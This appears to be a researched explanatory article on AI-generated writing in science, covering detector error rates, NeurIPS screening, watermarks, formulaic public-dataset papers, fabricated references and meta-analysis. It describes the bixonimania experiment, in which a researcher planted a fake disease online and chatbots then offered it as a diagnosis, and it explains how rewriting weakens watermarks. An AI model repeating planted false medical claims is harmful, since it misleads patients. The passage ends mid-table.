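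The detector makes errors at the same rate in both columns, yet at 1 in 200 a flagged reviewer would almost certainly have used an LLM, while for a flagged author it would be a coin toss. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of texts that really are AI-generated. If *p* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the share of AI-generated texts that the detector catches, then

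share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

When *p* is large, the second term in the brackets dominates and nearly all flags are correct, but when *p* is about as small as *f*, roughly half are wrong.

Most of the 199 papers probably were AI-generated, because Pangram puts its false-positive rate on arXiv papers at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, there would be no false accusations in a typical year. But an ICLR author accused on this evidence would have to rely on the company's figure, since the independent tests are too small to confirm it. The false-positive rate may also rise over time. People now read a lot of LLM prose, and if they start to write like it, tests on text from 2021 will overstate detectors' accuracy. Pangram says it will have to adjust as the language changes.

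Researchers who only want to estimate how common AI writing is can subtract the expected false positives. Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 200, the estimate for reviews would fall only slightly below 21%, so the finding that LLMs wrote about a fifth of them would still hold. The estimate for papers would halve, from 1% to 0.5%, but the mistake would harm no one. A committee that rejects papers can't make this correction, because it doesn't know which of the flagged authors are innocent. Thai and colleagues, who sell a detector or work with people who do, acknowledge that a false accusation can cause emotional trauma and damage a reputation.

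Punishing an individual therefore requires further evidence. A second detector is useful if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors that each erred independently on 1 text in 200 would both be wrong on only 1 in 40,000, but detectors trained on similar material probably share many of their errors. An invented reference is better evidence, because it is a fault whether a person or a machine wrote the paper. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares a flag to a metal detector going off, which leads to a search rather than an immediate arrest. It advises teachers to look at a student's revision history and talk with the student about the work. ICLR similarly had area chairs read the reviews that its detectors flagged.

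Detectors may also help a conference decide which papers to look at first. Emi found that reviewers gave lower scores to ICLR papers with more AI-generated text. Hasty authors may rely on LLMs more, although reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding machine-written.

### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

In June 2026 the organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, mainly because of their detector scores. The track's rules required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing "or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to declare how they had used AI. The organisers argued that LLM prose can drift from what the author meant, and that reviewers then have to do the checking. They accepted that an author could verify every line of a paper an LLM had rephrased, but said reviewers had no way to know whether the author had done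 so.

Pangram's detector gave 273 of about 970 submissions (28%) a score of 100%. Only 8% of the previous year's papers had scored that high. As a check, the organisers ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, which predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher.

The organisers still worried that a few AI-written sentences could push a whole 300-word window over the threshold, so they repeated the screening with windows of about 100 words. With only that change, the share of papers that scored at least 90% fell from 43% to 13%. Shorter windows also give the software less text to judge, so it misses more AI writing. Of ten position papers the organisers had generated with ChatGPT, three now scored below 90%.

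They also tested whether the detector would flag authors who followed the rules. They took a passage from each of ten human-written papers and had an LLM change it in various ways. The detector labelled none of the passages as AI-generated after permitted changes such as proofreading, but it flagged clearly forbidden uses, such as having the LLM write a passage from a one-sentence plan.

NeurIPS then set different thresholds according to what else it knew about the authors.

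| Detector score | Other grounds | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers in the track or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show they had complied |

The last group had until June 15 to supply a version history showing the paper before and after the LLM's edits. They also had to show that the LLM had added nothing of substance and that people had checked its changes. A version history is easier to supply for someone who wrote in an online editor that saves every draft than for someone who kept only the final file. The organisers said they might consider other evidence.

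So many papers scored high that few of them are likely to be false positives. Even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 200, only about five of the 301 papers in the table would be entirely human-written. But the rules did not ban all use of AI, and it is harder to tell how often the detector flags authors who used it as the rules allowed. All ten passages used to test this passed, but that result is statistically compatible with an error rate as high as about 25%. Scoring many windows of a paper gives less protection than it seems to, because an author who has an LLM polish the whole paper in the same way could trigger the same error in each window.

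According to BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated*, one rejected author complained on Reddit, and the discussion there raised a more general objection. NeurIPS used a high detector score as evidence that an author's declaration was false, then rejected the paper for the false declaration, so the reasoning was in effect circular. This is a fair criticism of how NeurIPS treated the 22 papers with the lower threshold. An author who truthfully declared no AI use but was wrongly given a score of 55% would have the paper rejected, normally with no right of appeal, while an author with the same score who admitted using AI would stay in. The test on papers from 2022 suggests that such mistakes are rare, but hearing appeals for so few papers would have taken little work. NeurIPS published its account before the June deadline, so the account doesn't include how many of the 123 other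 papers survived.

The organisers did not assess the quality of the rejected papers. Rejecting them spared reviewers a lot of reading, but probably also excluded some sound arguments.

### Watermarks

A statistical watermark is a pattern that an LLM puts into its choice of words. Thai and colleagues distinguish watermarking, which changes how the LLM generates text, from detectors like theirs, which work on any finished text. They cite a scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the LLM picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The LLM then slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words.

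If the lists are of equal size, someone who knows nothing about them will use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage, give or take 7. A watermarked passage might have 150, and the chance that a person would reach that number by luck is less than one in a trillion. As with the phrases that ICML hid in its papers, the checker can calculate the false-positive rate, so nobody has to worry that a plain or formulaic style will be mistaken for machine writing.

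Rewriting weakens the evidence, because the key no longer influences the choice of the changed words. If a person or another LLM replaces enough words to erase half of the pattern, the expected number of green words drops to 125. About 1 in 4,000 human-written texts would have that many by chance, so a conference that screened 20,000 human-written papers would see about five such cases. Longer texts make the watermark easier to detect, since the pattern adds up over more words. Watermarking also works poorly where the writer has little choice of words, as in a formula or a standard definition.

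The more serious difficulty is that only whoever runs the LLM can add the watermark. A journal would need the makers of all the popular LLMs to add watermarks and give it a way to check for them. Anyone can still download an open model and run it without a watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A watermark also doesn't show how the LLM was used, because an LLM that corrects an author's English leaves the same pattern as one that came up with the argument. No journal, conference or patent office seems to rely on watermarks to screen submissions.

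### Disclosure

Most journals ask authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI use and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy for the rest. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

Few authors comply with disclosure rules. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, about 0.1%, that disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate from the frequency of words typical of LLM writing that AI use in that last quarter was about 40 times as common as disclosure, which would put it at roughly 17%.

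The true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher. He and Bu searched for keywords and then had an LLM decide whether each passage was a disclosure. They say the 76 disclosures were in the methods or acknowledgements sections, but many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references, and a few ask for it in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Their estimate of AI use also applies to papers as a group and can't separate light polishing, which some journals let authors leave undeclared, from text that an LLM wrote. Even if they missed nine disclosures out of ten, AI use would still be about four times as common as disclosure.

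He and Bu also found that AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Most of the policies were meant to make AI use visible, not to prevent it, so this doesn't show that they failed. About two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is a better sign of failure because about 70% of the journals had one. If the policies encouraged disclosure, those journals should have had a larger share of the papers. But 76 papers are a small sample, the journals differ in size, and He and Bu did not know when each policy began, so some of the papers may predate the policies.

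Authors may not disclose AI use because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work, a possibility that Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) emphasised. Undisclosed use is unlikely to be caught, so the disclosure rule mostly exposes honest authors to this risk. Other authors may not know what counts as use. Bradford, writing in The Scientist, quotes a critic named Glynn, who doesn't think the findings justify detection software. He would rather publishers dropped exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundary, and retracted papers more quickly when the misuse of AI is obvious.

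## Formulaic health papers made from public datasets

Since about 2021, journals have published rapidly growing numbers of formulaic health papers that test one exposure against one disease in a public dataset. LLMs make these papers quicker to write, but the growth began before ChatGPT came out. Such a paper can use real data, cite real references and read well, and still report a false link between the exposure and the disease. The error comes from how researchers searched for the link, whether or not an LLM wrote the text.

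### The recipe

The best-documented source is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which the US government runs in two-year cycles of about 10,000 people each. The survey includes interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and its latest release has more than 700 variables (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*). Anyone can download the data, and free software packages can fetch them and run the standard analyses.

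An author picks an exposure, such as vitamin C intake, and a disease, such as depression. The usual method is logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of having the disease change with the exposure. The author runs it several times, adding factors such as age, sex and smoking. If the result is statistically significant, an LLM can help write the paper. For the next paper, the author changes the exposure or the disease, or swaps the two.

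Arch Mainous describes an even less selective version in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025), in which a group correlates a matrix of variables and looks for significant results without any hypothesis. He points out that using data from a respected survey also gives a paper instant credibility. One such analysis can be sound, and studies of public data are useful for measuring how common a disease is or suggesting questions for later research. The trouble comes from how many analyses people run and which ones they publish.

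### Why testing many pairs produces false findings

A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real link between two variables. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If they test 1,000 pairs of variables with no real link, about 50 will be significant by chance. Readers who see only the papers reporting those 50 results cannot tell that the other 950 tests found nothing significant.

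Suppose there are also 50 pairs with a real link, and the test detects 80% of them. The researchers will have 40 true findings and 50 false ones, so more than half of their significant results will be wrong. The 700 variables in NHANES form about 245,000 pairs. Even if none were related, about 12,000 would appear significant.

An author can also test the same pair in several ways. NHANES recruits new people for each survey, so the ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 give ten separate chances of a false positive. If no link exists, the probability that at least one survey shows a significant link at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing men and women separately, or different age groups, adds more chances.

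### What Suchak and colleagues found

Suchak and colleagues searched PubMed and Scopus for papers with "NHANES" in the title along with words such as "association" and "cross-sectional". Two researchers screened the results and kept studies that linked a single predictor to a health condition. They found 341 such studies in 147 journals.

| Published | Single-factor NHANES papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25 in total, about 4 a year |
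| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to October 9 | 190 |

The narrow search will have missed many similar papers with different titles. Its results still suggest when the growth began, although the early numbers are small.

Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a different significant link or a new analysis of an earlier one. None corrected for multiple testing, since each paper tested only one main hypothesis. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as a single set and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which aims to limit the share of false findings among the results that remain significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, and the one at rank *k* must be no greater than

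0.05 × *k* ÷ (28 × 3.93)

where 3.93 is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/28, an allowance for tests that are related to one another. Only 13 of the 28 links survived. Two papers with p-values of 0.008 just missed, because the limit at rank 15 was 0.0068.

This result depends heavily on the choice of correction. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg method omits the factor of 3.93, and all 28 links would remain significant under it because the largest p-value was 0.044. But 28 undercounts the tests, since it includes only published links. If researchers had tested about 110 exposures and found nothing significant among the unpublished ones, the milder method would also leave 13 links. Testing that many exposures is plausible with a survey of 700 variables, so the finding is reasonable, though it doesn't prove that the other 15 links are false.

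A link that survives the correction doesn't show that the exposure causes depression either. One of the papers linked depression to low vitamin D, but Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, cite a more careful NHANES analysis in which the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. People who cannot afford good food may have both low vitamin D and depression, and correcting for multiple testing doesn't remove this error. Maupin and colleagues found three papers reporting the simple link, which had 30 citations in total, compared with two for the more careful analysis.

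Suchak and colleagues also checked which survey years authors used. Of 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a number calculated from blood cell counts, ten left out some of the available years. Two of these papers linked the index to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020. Authors can have good reasons for leaving out years, such as a change in the questionnaire. Without an explanation, though, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried several periods and kept the one that gave the result they wanted.

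### Repeated papers and other datasets

Researchers have also repeatedly published the same NHANES analyses. Maupin and colleagues looked for papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that tested the same exposure and outcome in essentially the same population. They found 411, covering 156 exposure-outcome pairs. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled. Six papers in one year linked chronic kidney disease to the "oxidative balance score", a measure based on diet and lifestyle. Sometimes the same journal published the same analysis more than once.

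The trend extends well beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) started with 36 health datasets and used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast counts for the following years. In 2025, the counts for nine datasets exceeded the forecast range. Those nine accounted for 23,005 papers, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than expected.

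| Dataset | What it contains | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics | 17.4 times |
| TriNetX | Patient records from health institutions | 8.0 times |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | 5.6 times |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4 times |
| UK Biobank | Health and genetic data from British volunteers | 2.3 times |

The number of papers grew only 1.2-fold for the median dataset and 1.4-fold for the comparison group, papers mentioning genomics. Titles also became more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 69% of CDC WONDER paper titles in 2025, up from 20% in 2022.

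Spick and colleagues did not read the 11,577 extra papers individually, so the figure is not a count of bad papers. Some of the growth has good causes, such as new data from UK Biobank. But weak papers on some of these datasets could do harm. For example, doctors and patients report side effects to FAERS voluntarily, so the reports cannot show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A formulaic paper based on them could make a safe drug look dangerous. The GRADE Working Group warns in *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) that systematic reviewers also have to sift through such papers.

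Papers using Mendelian randomisation have surged in a similar way. This method uses genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure to test whether the exposure causes a disease. Public summaries of genetic studies let researchers repeat the method with one exposure after another. An editorial, *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* (2025), reports that requests to review such papers were arriving at an unprecedented rate.

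### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Nobody has shown how many of these papers an LLM helped to write. Suchak et al., Maupin et al. and Spick et al. all infer AI's role mainly from timing and how easy the work has become. None of the three teams ran an AI-text detector on the papers.

The timing of the NHANES papers only partly fits AI as the cause. Their number tripled from 11 in 2021 to 33 in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. The number then rose about 2.5-fold in 2023 and, if papers kept appearing at the same pace after October 9, 2024, roughly tripled that year. Growth was therefore about as fast after ChatGPT's release as before it. Ready-made software, a template that others could copy and pressure to publish may explain the start of the surge. LLMs may have kept it going, since writing without them would eventually have limited the number of papers.

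Papers using other datasets surged at different times. The number of FAERS papers rose above its earlier trend only in 2024, and the larger jumps for TriNetX and CDC WONDER came in 2025. Spick and colleagues suggest that authors discovered the datasets one after another. Better LLMs may also have contributed, but publication counts cannot separate these explanations.

Maupin and colleagues showed that LLMs can produce reworded versions of published papers that pass a standard plagiarism check, which makes large-scale copying possible. They see no plausible explanation for the surge in redundant papers other than paper mills selling the same work to different customers. That seems too strong, because authors who independently choose from the same list of exposures and diseases will also produce matching papers. The number of these matches grows roughly with the square of the number of papers,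 so a fourfold increase in formulaic papers would be enough to produce about sixteen times as many matches, close to the increase they found. The totals therefore do not prove that copying is common, though it may well be.

### Paper mills and the cancer literature

Paper mills sell fake or low-quality papers to researchers who need publications. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) dates the first reports of them to the 2010s and cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill publications over 20 years. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected papers and closed 19 journals. Many mills did not need LLMs because they worked from templates, changing the name of a gene or a cancer and keeping most of the sentences.

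Traditional mill papers often contain invented experiments or reused images, which investigators can sometimes spot. A mill that uses NHANES needs neither, because the data are real and the calculation may be correct. Suchak and colleagues do not allege that any of the papers they studied came from a mill. Mills also have customers in rich countries. The growth in TriNetX papers came mostly from the United States, while Chinese institutions accounted for much of the growth in papers using seven of the other datasets.

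Scancar and colleagues trained BERT, a language model much older and smaller than the LLMs behind chatbots, to recognise cancer papers that resemble known paper-mill products. They used the titles and abstracts of 2,202 papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine papers, holding some of each back for testing. The presumably genuine papers came mainly from leading journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese research. The researchers also tested the model on 3,094 papers that image experts suspected of coming from mills, along with 3,100 new controls.

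The model was 91% accurate. It flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The share of papers flagged rose greatly over those years, including in the most prestigious 10% of journals.

The number of wrong flags depends on how the model's errors are split between genuine papers and mill papers, which the 91% accuracy figure does not show. The researchers set the model's threshold to reduce false positives. The table shows how much this choice matters, assuming the model has the same error rates on the whole literature as on a test set with equal numbers of genuine and mill papers.

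| If the model flags this share of genuine papers | Genuine papers among the 261,245 flagged | Implied share of all cancer papers from mills |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 24,000 (9%) | 11% |
| 4% | about 98,000 (38%) | 7% |
| 9% | about 236,000 (90%) | 1% |

Even if the false-positive rate was measured accurately on the test papers, it might be higher across the whole literature. The controls came largely from elite journals and a few countries, while most genuine research appears in ordinary journals and comes from many more places. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions. Mills have many customers in China, but honest Chinese authors may also use phrases that are common in the retracted papers. Scancar and colleagues tried to limit this bias by adding Taiwanese papers and 101 papers from mainland Chinese institutions to the controls, but those 101 came from only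 four top journals.

A flag means only that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers, not that the paper is fraudulent or that an LLM wrote it. Scancar and colleagues call the method a statistical screen. Like an AI detector's flag, a flag from this screen is a reason to check a paper more closely but a poor reason to retract it.

### What journals and data owners can do

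Some publishers now ask for more evidence. Frontiers had published 29% of the redundant papers that Maupin and colleagues found. It now requires validation for Mendelian randomisation studies and for papers based solely on computational studies of public data. Its *Editorial policies and publication ethics* accept an independent group of patients or a laboratory experiment as validation. The publisher PLOS has set common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset, and asks authors to submit a standard reporting checklist. The German medical site DocCheck describes a stricter practice, in which PLOS automatically rejects such papers unless the authors have done further work to show the findings are robust.

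Checking a result in a second, independent dataset is a strong defence against chance findings. Of 1,000 pairs of variables with no real link, about 50 will look significant in the first dataset, but only about one of those will also be significant in the same direction in the second. This check does not remove errors that both analyses share, such as failing to account for poverty, and an author can search the second dataset selectively too.

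The *Journal of Global Health* instead requires authors who use open data to complete a detailed checklist, which Igor Rudan and colleagues (2025) set out in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses public data, considers the publishers' new policies reasonable and says such checklists take time but improve the work, according to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. DocCheck, however, reports concern that the rules will burden independent researchers and those at poorer institutions, for whom free data are especially valuable. A laboratory experiment or a second group of patients can cost far more than the original analysis.

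No published study seems to have measured a fall in submissions or publications since these rules came in. McDonald, in *When it comes to open health data, how open is too open?*, cites a report in *Science* that journals had rejected thousands of papers. But rejected papers can be submitted elsewhere, and Maupin and colleagues warn that the rules may have diverted weak papers to other journals. The redundant papers they found had appeared in 112 journals, so authors have many places to submit. The totals for 2025 cannot show whether the rules reduced publications, because many papers published that year were already under review when the rules arrived in the second half of the year.

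If researchers recorded their hypothesis and planned analysis before looking at the data, a practice called pre-registration, selective searching would be easier to detect. But anyone can download the NHANES data, find a significant link and then register it as a prediction. Spick and colleagues therefore want data owners to combine pre-registration with controlled access. An owner could require a plan before releasing the data, and a journal could compare the plan with the finished paper. Suchak and colleagues suggest that each paper carry an application number, as UK Biobank already arranges.

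Controlled access alone has not kept the number of papers down. TriNetX is open only to people at institutions with a licence, yet the number of papers using it increased eightfold in three years. Researchers must also apply for access to the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, another of the nine datasets with fast-growing numbers of papers. Vetting applicants does little if they can then test as many pairs of variables as they like.

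Spick and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that journals could stop publishing simple associations found in public data. Anyone can now calculate these associations, so journals could treat them as already available online. The data would stay open, and authors would have much less reason to mass-produce such papers. Editors would still have to decide which associations were simple enough to exclude.

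## Literature reviews: invented references and an invented disease

A sceptical reader can open the formulaic health papers, but LLMs also cite works that do not exist or give invented details for works that do. By 2025 these fabricated references had appeared in the proceedings of leading conferences and in a small but growing share of medical papers. Systematic reviewers should notice most of them, because they have to obtain every study they include. A real document with invented findings is harder to detect. In 2024 a Swedish researcher posted preprints about an eye condition she had made up, and a medical journal published an article that treated it as real.

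### How far a false item can travel

A fabricated reference can enter a systematic review during the search, when a reviewer asks an LLM for relevant studies or copies entries from another paper's reference list. It may pass the first screening if its title sounds relevant. It should fail soon afterwards, because there is no text to read and no results to extract.

Traditional reviews have no such barrier. An author can cite a paper for one sentence of background without opening it, and readers will assume the author has read it.

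A false study that exists as a paper can pass through every stage of a systematic review. Reviewers can download it, record its results and average them with those of other studies, and later authors then cite the average.

| What is wrong | What happens in a systematic review | Does looking up the reference reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Reviewers cannot obtain it, so it drops out | Usually |
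| The work exists but some details are wrong | Reviewers can usually find it by its title | Often, along with many harmless slips |
| The work exists but does not support the claim | Reviewers notice if they read it | No |
| The work exists but its findings are invented | It may reach the combined result | No |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, believe it is more common for a paper to cite a real work for a claim that work does not contain than to cite a work that does not exist. There is no comparable count of the first kind of error, because someone has to read both the citing paper and the cited work to find each case.

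### Why LLMs invent references

An LLM writes by picking likely next words. References follow a strict pattern of surnames, a year, a title in the field's vocabulary and a journal, so an LLM can produce a convincing reference without any record of such a paper. It may cite a famous paper correctly because the same reference appeared many times in its training data. On an obscure subject, it is more likely to attach a known researcher's name to a plausible title. An LLM connected to a search engine can copy the details from a database, but it may still fill gaps with guesses.

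The fabricated references in real papers fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that when the names in them matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. Fortune (2026) describes some fabricated references as blends of several real papers and others as entirely invented. An analysis of 100 examples from NeurIPS papers, cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), classed 66 as total fabrications and found several wrong details in every example.

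The same paper cites a test of 13 LLMs in which 14% to 95% of the references were fabricated. Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references, partly because authors find many of their references in other ways and check some of those an LLM suggests.

### How many get published

GPTZero, a company that makes a tool for finding fabricated references, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. It confirmed 100 fabricated references in 51 papers, about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

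Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimated in *Phantom References* that about one NeurIPS 2025 paper in 20 had at least two references that were probably fabricated, a much higher figure than GPTZero's. GPTZero listed only cases it had confirmed, and said it had found hundreds. Russinovich and colleagues counted probable cases, including real titles with largely wrong author lists. The true share of affected papers is therefore probably above 1%, but how far above depends on how often their software was wrong.

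The main source for medicine is an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of about 2.5 million published between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

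Topaz's team checked references that carried a DOI or a PubMed number, identifiers that lead to a database record. Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the team counted a reference as fabricated if the record described a different work and the cited title did not appear in the main scholarly databases. The team used an LLM to help screen out mere formatting differences and checked the results by hand.

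Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints. They first searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. They then removed non-academic sources, cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some genuine works always remain unmatched, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT and treated the excess as fabricated references.

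| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (mostly journal papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

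The two studies' estimates for medicine differ by a factor of more than 30. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper and found about 1.4 fabricated ones in each affected paper, so its rate for 2025 works out at roughly one reference in 12,500. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is one in 370. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit left out the 28 million references without an identifier, and an LLM can invent a title without inventing a DOI. Zhao and colleagues may also overcount, because their method attributes any rise in unmatched references to fabrication, even if some of it comes from more citations of obscure but genuine works. The *Lancet* figure is better treated as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' as a rough estimate of the total.

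Neither method can establish that an LLM invented a particular reference. Paper mills also invent references, and people have always made mistakes when copying them. Still, Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of nonexistent references in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing, which makes LLMs the most likely cause of most of the increase.

The fabricated references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore look ordinary, and many may be sound apart from one or two references that nobody checked. Their authors tended to have published less before 2023 and to work in small teams.

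### How a fabricated reference gains standing

Existing checks miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues obtained data on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Fabricated references were about 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers, but most papers pass moderation, so an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through. These figures predate arXiv's suspension rule. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Some of those may cite real works that the databases lack, so editors would have had no reason to remove them.

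Once a journal publishes a paper with a fabricated reference, other authors may copy the reference. Google Scholar also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' citations. Someone who looks up the title may find such an entry and conclude that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that these entries for nonexistent works have multiplied since 2024.

This copying could also make their own count too low. In the last step of their search, they accepted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A fabricated reference that enough authors had copied would pass this test, so the method will miss more fabricated references as copying continues.

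### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into LLMs. She explained the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She knew that many LLMs learn from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, so she mentioned the condition in a few places online. She also made up a researcher at a non-existent university, because she expected an academic source to carry more weight. Her team put two fake studies on a preprint server in 2024.

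The preprints contained many clues that the work was invented. By her account, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser". The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up and that its 50 participants did not exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

Chatbots nevertheless began to offer bixonimania as a diagnosis. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. That summary is AI-generated, but Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* also names ChatGPT and Gemini. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, a chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out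 and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue light.

In November 2024 the medical journal Cureus published a study by three dermatologists at an Indian medical institute, covering 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was under way. Its fourth reference is one of the fake preprints, listed with its author's name and a title that describes it as a randomised trial with an "r-BS design".

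The article does not explain how its authors found the preprint. An LLM may have suggested it, but they could also have found it with an ordinary search. Either way, nobody who read its methods section could have taken it for a real trial. The false sentence did not affect the study's own data, which showed a link between screen time and darker skin, but it made that link look better supported than it was.

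Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the preprint server has since taken both papers down. The opinion site Legal Insurrection reports in *Bixonimania* (2026) that Cureus retracted the article.

The case shows that a few web pages and two absurd preprints can be enough to get a false claim into chatbots and then a journal, but not how often this happens. Osmanovic Thunström doesn't report how many questions she asked or how often the name came up, and she didn't invent a second disease for comparison. A made-up name is also easier to spread than a false claim about aspirin, which would have to compete with thousands of real papers, because no genuine source contradicts it. She says the Cureus article made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, which is plausible, but she gives no measurements from before and after its publication.

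A reference checker would have passed this citation while the preprint was online, because the title, authors and web address all led to a real document.

### When an LLM chooses the papers

An LLM can also mislead a reviewer when all the papers it provides are genuine. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, assembled 280 papers on how food systems change. They had an LLM pick the best ones and write a review, then write another from papers they had picked themselves. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. Although the researchers had not asked for either slant, the review based on the LLM's selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on their own selection was critical and paid attention to power.

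This comparison shows how much a review can depend on the selection of papers, and a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell what is missing. It does not show that the LLM chose worse, because it was a single qualitative comparison with the researchers' own choices. Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern on a larger scale. In papers with fabricated references, even the genuine references favoured prominent authors more than the references in similar papers did.

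A systematic review's fixed protocol gives some protection, but reviewers lose much of it if an LLM applies the criteria and nobody checks a sample of its decisions. Lahlou and colleagues concluded that an LLM can widen a search but saves less time than people hope, because reviewers need to know the literature to spot what the LLM missed.

### What one false study does to an average

A fraudster who wanted to influence medical practice would leave out the Starship Enterprise. Counts of fabricated references do not measure the harm such a study could do, because its references may all be genuine. The harm comes from the way reviewers combine results. In the simplest method, they weight each study's result *y* by its precision:

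combined result = sum of (*w* × *y*) ÷ sum of *w*, where *w* = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

The standard error measures how much a result could vary by chance, and it is smaller in larger studies. Suppose that four genuine trials of a treatment for depression find improvements of 2, 1, 0 and −1 points on a rating scale, each with a standard error of 2. A fabricated trial then reports an improvement of 3 points with a standard error of 1, which a trial with four times as many patients might have.

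| Trials included | Combined improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
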